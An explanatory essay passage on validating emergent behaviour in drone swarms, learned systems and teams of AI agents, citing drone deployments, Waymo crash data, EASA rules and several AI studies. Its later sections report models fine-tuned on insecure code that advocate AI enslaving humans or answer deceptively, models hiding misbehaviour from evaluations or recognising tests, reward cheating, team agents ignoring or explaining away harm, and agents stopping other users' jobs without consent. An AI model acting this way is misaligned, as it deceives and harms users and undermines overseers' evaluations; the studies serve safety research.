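In 2024, *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* stated that, after more than 50 years of research, no engineered swarm was yet solving practical problems. This claim was already doubtful. The head of the Ukrainian-American company Swarmer told AFP that its early swarm technology had been in combat since April 2024 (*Sci-fi or battlefield reality*, The Standard).

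The systems now in military use rely less on emergence than the word "swarm" suggests. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes groups of drones that carry cargo to the front and helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month. An operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for the whole group to prevent collisions. The operator takes manual control of each drone in the final minutes. Engineers can trace the group's movements to the central route calculation, which they could not do with the Bristol swarm.

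Some systems let drones do more on their own. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes a Ukrainian system called Pasika, whose drones fly to an area by themselves and circle there, communicating by radio, until an operator assigns targets. Swarmer has used one scout with two bombers in action and tested groups of up to 25.

Russian V2U attack drones follow a local rule in which wing colour gives each drone its place in a queue, and each takes over a target if it sees the one before it miss. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind it may follow. Validators have to look for this kind of unwanted emergent behaviour, which can happen even if every drone applies the rule correctly.

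People in the field disagree about how mature the technology is. The head of Ukraine's Defense AI Center told AFP in 2026 that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase", and the head of another Ukrainian company called them "totally overhyped". In June, Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reported that the French company Thales had begun flight trials of a system that lets one operator control a group of drones. Combat use shows that an army finds a system worth having, but it doesn't show how dependable the system is without published failure rates.

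Civil regulators have approved more limited operations. Skydio, an American drone maker, reports in its advertisement *The BVLOS revolution continues* that in September 2025 the FAA allowed one Las Vegas police pilot to oversee up to four drones. The New York Power Authority and a dozen other agencies later received similar permission. The uses Skydio describes, such as separate inspections and patrols, do not depend on behaviour that emerges from the drones' interactions.

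A NASA-sponsored working group is preparing for larger numbers of aircraft. In February, it was still developing simulations to estimate when human operators must intervene, and identifying gaps in the regulations, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026). As of December 2026, there is no public sign that any regulator has certified a swarm whose required behaviour is emergent.

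### One task with and without a central controller

The most direct way to find out whether swarms are harder to validate would be to build the same system twice, once with a central controller and once as a swarm, and record how much work it takes to reach equal confidence in each. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, comparing performance and the effect of failures.

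They simulated ground robots that had to visit all 256 squares of an arena four metres wide, under five kinds of control:

- Each robot wandered at random.
- The robots wandered, but hovering drones told them to leave crowded areas.
- Several drones organised themselves into a hierarchy and led the robots in a line.
- A single drone with a view of the whole arena led the line.
- A single drone directed each robot along a route planned beforehand.

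In 2,000 trials, the three more centralised methods performed much better when nothing broke. Using these methods, eight robots visited at least 99.9% of the squares on average, compared with about 92% for the two wandering methods, which also took roughly twice as long.

When half the robots stopped partway through, the wandering methods reached about 80% of the squares and the more centralised methods about 60%, but the wandering robots had up to three times as long. After equal time, the more centralised methods had usually covered as much or more. With six of the eight robots broken, all five methods performed about equally. Redundancy therefore made the wandering robots' performance fall more slowly, but seldom made it better than that of the more centralised methods.

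The experiment favoured the centralised methods in one way and disadvantaged them in another. The supervising drones never failed, although losing a single leader could stop the centralised methods and would not affect robots that wander without supervision. However, the centralised methods could not change their routes after losing robots, and Jamshidpey and colleagues expect that rerouting would have made them much more tolerant of failures.

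Coverage varied more from trial to trial with the wandering methods than with the planned routes, so engineers would need more runs to estimate the wandering methods' average coverage to the same precision. But the planned routes relied on accurate knowledge of the arena, which engineers would have to check separately for each new site. Neither wandering method represents the Bristol swarm well, because a robot wandering alone still covers ground, whereas a lone Bristol robot cannot find the beacon at all.

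## Whether the counter-argument extends to learned behaviour and teams of AI agents

People wrote every rule that the Bristol robots follow, but many machines now acquire their behaviour through training. These include large language models, neural networks that produce text and can act as agents when a program lets them use tools. Only part of Winfield, Harper and Nembrini's 2005 argument applies to trained machines.

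The premise that nobody can completely test a complex system applies even more strongly to learned behaviour. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word prompts, and language models accept prompts thousands of words long. The premise that conventional systems also fail through interaction still holds, since it concerns only conventional systems.

The premise that validating a single unit is familiar work does not hold for learned behaviour. A reviewer can read the alpha rule in a few minutes and work out why it can split a swarm at a single link, but a neural network's weights contain no rule that a reviewer could read this way.

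The advantage of identical units partly applies to teams of AI agents. Copies of a model have the same weights, so engineers can test one copy and learn something about all of them. However, copies behave differently when they receive different instructions and messages, and they share every design error.

The argument therefore covers a team of AI agents only if engineers can validate a single model without being able to read it.

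### Assurance without understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that classical assurance of high-risk computer systems requires "near-complete understanding" of how the critical components behave. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest targets, so engineers need good reasons to trust a component before they test it. With conventional software, those reasons come from knowing what each part does, how it does it and how it could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning.

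Their remedy is to trust the learned component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems. For example, a neural network might steer a delivery robot while a short, conventionally written program cuts the motors whenever a laser scanner detects something within a metre. Engineers then need to understand the short program and the scanner almost completely, but not the network. The runtime check that stopped drones from colliding is a guard of this kind, and it would work equally well if a neural network flew the drones.

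Guards are harder to build when they have to recognise things. A program that must brake for pedestrians but not for blowing leaves probably needs to use machine learning itself. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining several different sensors and models, and restricting each to a narrow set of conditions. The problem is worse for language models, because a guard against dangerous medical advice has to interpret the advice.

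A later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), criticises the shift in attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and argues for a shift in the opposite direction. This resembles Littlewood and Strigini's advice to design the surroundings so that software does not need extreme dependability.

Research into how neural networks work has not yet supplied the missing understanding. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

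Engineers may therefore be able to explain a swarm's behaviour much better than a neural network's, even if nobody coded the behaviour that matters in either. Bloomfield and Rushby's requirement counts heavily against the network, but much less against a small swarm with one well-understood rule.

### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best evidence that engineers can show that a machine with learned parts is dependable without fully understanding it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

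The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It takes the human rates from police reports and mileage records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the company raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to include them. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

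| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The advantage was smaller for rear-end collisions with injuries, of which there were 88, compared with an expected 169.

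The figure for serious crashes is based on only three crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

This is the company's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that the federal regulator requires, its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. One objection is that the human average includes old cars with fewer safety features. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in cars built between 2018 and 2021.

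Testing works here because the target is the human crash rate, which is high enough to test against. By the formula for failure-free tests, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less often than human drivers, who have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. Aviation's targets are much stricter. If Waymo's cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they had one serious crash every 4.5 million hours, whereas the limit for failures that would destroy an airliner is about one every billion hours.

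Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare on their own, and Waymo states that it has not driven far enough for such a comparison to be statistically significant. If human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Any fatal crash would increase the distance needed.

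The results also apply only where the cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo adds that its cities get no appreciable snow and that it had driven too few freeway miles to make a comparison. The miles cover many versions of the software, as the airliners' flying hours did. The record also reflects the whole service, including the staff who remotely give the cars information in unusual situations.

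These figures also could not have justified putting the first driverless car on the road, because Waymo collected them afterwards. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether each new version is ready, and later checks that process against the crash statistics. Developers of a new learned system start with no such record, as do developers of a new kind of swarm.

### Aviation rules for machine learning

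Aviation authorities rely heavily on tracing requirements to code, and machine learning breaks that link. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a conference of aviation authorities that requirements passed down to components in the usual way may not fully describe learned behaviour. EASA considers a model's behaviour inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it.

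EASA therefore wants evidence about the data as well as the finished system. Developers would have to show how they selected and labelled the data and whether it represents the system's operating conditions. They would also have to test how well the model performs on new inputs and monitor it in service for any decline. The amount of evidence would depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. By the same reasoning that Bloomfield and Rushby apply to guards, an AI tool used by developers may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

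The European rules are unfinished. EASA's first proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works alongside them under human oversight. According to Unmanned Airspace, it deals with systems that learn from fixed sets of data and leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) for later. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

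In June 2026, EASA also issued draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Guidance on these systems is therefore at an earlier stage than the proposed rules for assistants. Regulating assistants first makes sense for safety, because a pilot who can reject a system's advice is a safeguard, as long as the pilot does not come to trust the advice too much.

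The industry standard is also taking a long time. A joint committee of two standards bodies began work in 2019 on ED-324/ARP6983, which would do for machine learning some of what DO-178C does for conventional software. In an August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while a EUROCAE web page gave 31 December 2026.

The EU's general AI law will not fill the gap by itself. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the law applies to civil aviation only to a limited extent and relies on aviation rules to incorporate its requirements.

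### Narrow training with broad effects

The clearest example of a language model behaving in ways its trainers did not foresee comes from *Emergent misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved acceptably, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it.

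The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers advocated AI enslaving humans, gave dangerous advice or were deceptive. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), this happened about 20% of the time with GPT-4o and about 50% with GPT-4.1, a later model.

Neither of two controls had this effect: training on secure code, and training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it mattered that the assistant appeared to be deceiving someone who wanted help.

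Other researchers have produced the same effect with different data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effect also arose in models that had learned to cheat to earn rewards in training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

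This makes it hard to limit the retesting after a change. When engineers change one function in a conventional program, they can often trace which other functions use it and concentrate their tests on those. Someone who had tested only the programming ability of Betley and colleagues' model would have found the insecure code but missed the wider misalignment. Questions on other subjects would have revealed it easily. If 20% of answers are misaligned, 20 independent questions have about a 99% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer. As with hazard analysis of swarms, the difficulty is that somebody must decide what to check.

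Later work partly explains this. The activity in one layer of a neural network is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that training on different kinds of bad advice pushed this activity in nearly the same direction. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that adding that direction to a normal model caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned, and that removing it from a misaligned model removed the misalignment.

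Engineers may therefore be able to predict or control an important property without understanding every weight, much as a coarse description can predict the large structures in a cellular automaton. But when the researchers who trained Llama used a related technique to adjust its internal activity towards honesty, they only roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers, to between 21% and 24%. They also knew which fault they were trying to correct, which a validator usually does not.

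Misalignment that ordinary tests miss is a worse problem for validators. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed that mixing in harmless data, or adding harmless training afterwards, could make a model look normal in general evaluations while it still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. Some models also show signs of recognising tests, an issue that *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* raises about Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This makes behaviour in tests weaker evidence of behaviour in use.

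### When a team does worse than one of its members

Emergent misalignment arises inside one model, so testers can find it by questioning a single copy. A team of agents can also fail when every member behaves well alone, as the Bristol swarm did under the alpha rule, and only testing the whole team can reveal this. But the agents' messages and actions are usually recorded, often in plain English, so engineers can investigate what happened between agents more easily than what happened inside one.

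*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks, using five models from Anthropic. In the first task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had records for 400 patients, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

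The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, because one that kept to the budget could treat only 14 of the 100 patients and so catch at most half of the cases. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents favoured.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each programmer. The programmers could not message one another, but they shared a workspace. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

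The second task was to write a program that recommends news articles, with one goal for views and another for avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on the first task would have predicted this. A good score for a single agent, or for a team on a different task, is therefore poor evidence that a team will do well.

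The misinformation goal was impossible to meet even on its own. Half of the 90 test articles were misinformation, so any list of 50 had to include at least five of them (10%), but the limit was 5%. This does not invalidate the comparison, because single agents and teams faced the same limit, but it makes the task less realistic.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data and so discover that it missed sepsis cases. When they did discover the problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Each agent was keeping to its assigned task, which is usually what people want it to do.

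The researchers estimated how much of the gap between single agents and teams these behaviours explain. Averaged over the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. After they adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7.

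These estimates have weaknesses. The researchers told a language model how each run ended before it labelled the agents' behaviour, which may have influenced its labels. In runs where agents test more, they may also be more cautious for some other reason.

The results for the remedies are better evidence, because the researchers decided which teams received them. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any module, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. A safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work raised it by 15 points. Using both raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

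In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical requests such as evading sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones. The gap between ordinary teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models.

These teams were organised much more like a conventional complex system than a swarm. A manager divided the required functions among specified components, and the failure arose between them. The result supports Winfield and colleagues' point that top-down design does not prevent emergent failures. The remedy is to make someone responsible for the safety of the whole system, as engineering projects commonly do.

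### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups of agents with no common manager. Each agent served a different user, and the users' requests competed for something they shared. The study compared these groups with a single coordinating agent that served every user. It used 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

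The teams did worse in all four settings. The results for two Anthropic models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome, include:

| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for research | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

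In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Performance depended on the number of agents, as it does in swarms. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For one OpenAI model, it fell from 82% to 25%. The scenarios also changed as teams grew, so team size may not be the only cause, but a test with four agents would have been a poor guide to how sixteen would perform.

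More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams that could not send messages succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams that could. Teams without messaging still shared patient notes and a calendar, so they could coordinate through those.

In the computing task, agents running on the OpenAI and Alibaba models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a test that measured only the group's total output would have rewarded it. Validation therefore needs more than one criterion, as it did with the drones that hover safely but do no work.

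The remedies differed between settings:

- **Computing budget:** a team lead with no jobs of its own helped teams of every size. When told to put the most valuable work first, it took teams of four and eight past the coordinator, but not teams of sixteen.
- **Code queue:** a lead, a stated order of priority and an early decision to drop the last item raised both models to 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order.
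- **Clinic:** instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish each booking before ending the call raised Opus 5 teams to 95% and Sonnet 5 teams to 92%. Both beat a coordinator that did not have these instructions.
- **Meals and trips:** a lead made almost no difference, but a check in the booking software did.

The last case resembles the timing faults of conventional software. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the special request, but it received the message before committing the order in only 47% to 67% of runs. The researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, then reran cases that had failed. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of reruns with this check, compared with 46% of reruns without it. For Sonnet 5 teams, the figures were 62% and 30%.

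Engineers could find and fix this fault without understanding the models' weights, just as programmers can fix a deadlock by changing the order in which threads take locks. The check guarantees only that the message reaches the agent. Whether the agent respects the request still depends on the model, and more than a quarter of the reruns failed even with the check.

Such teams are easier to test than physical swarms in one respect, because engineers can run the actual agents in many copies of a software workspace at once, but the testing takes a lot of computation. In one run of each of 74 of the scenarios, Opus 5 teams processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models handle text. Showing with 95% confidence that teams fail less than 1% of the time in each scenario would take about 300 runs of each without a failure, or about 1 trillion tokens. A new version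 of the model would have to be tested again.

Paliskara and colleagues also warn that a shared workspace may have no team lead. Agents from different companies may meet there without anyone having designed them as a team, and then no single developer can test the whole system or add the missing check.
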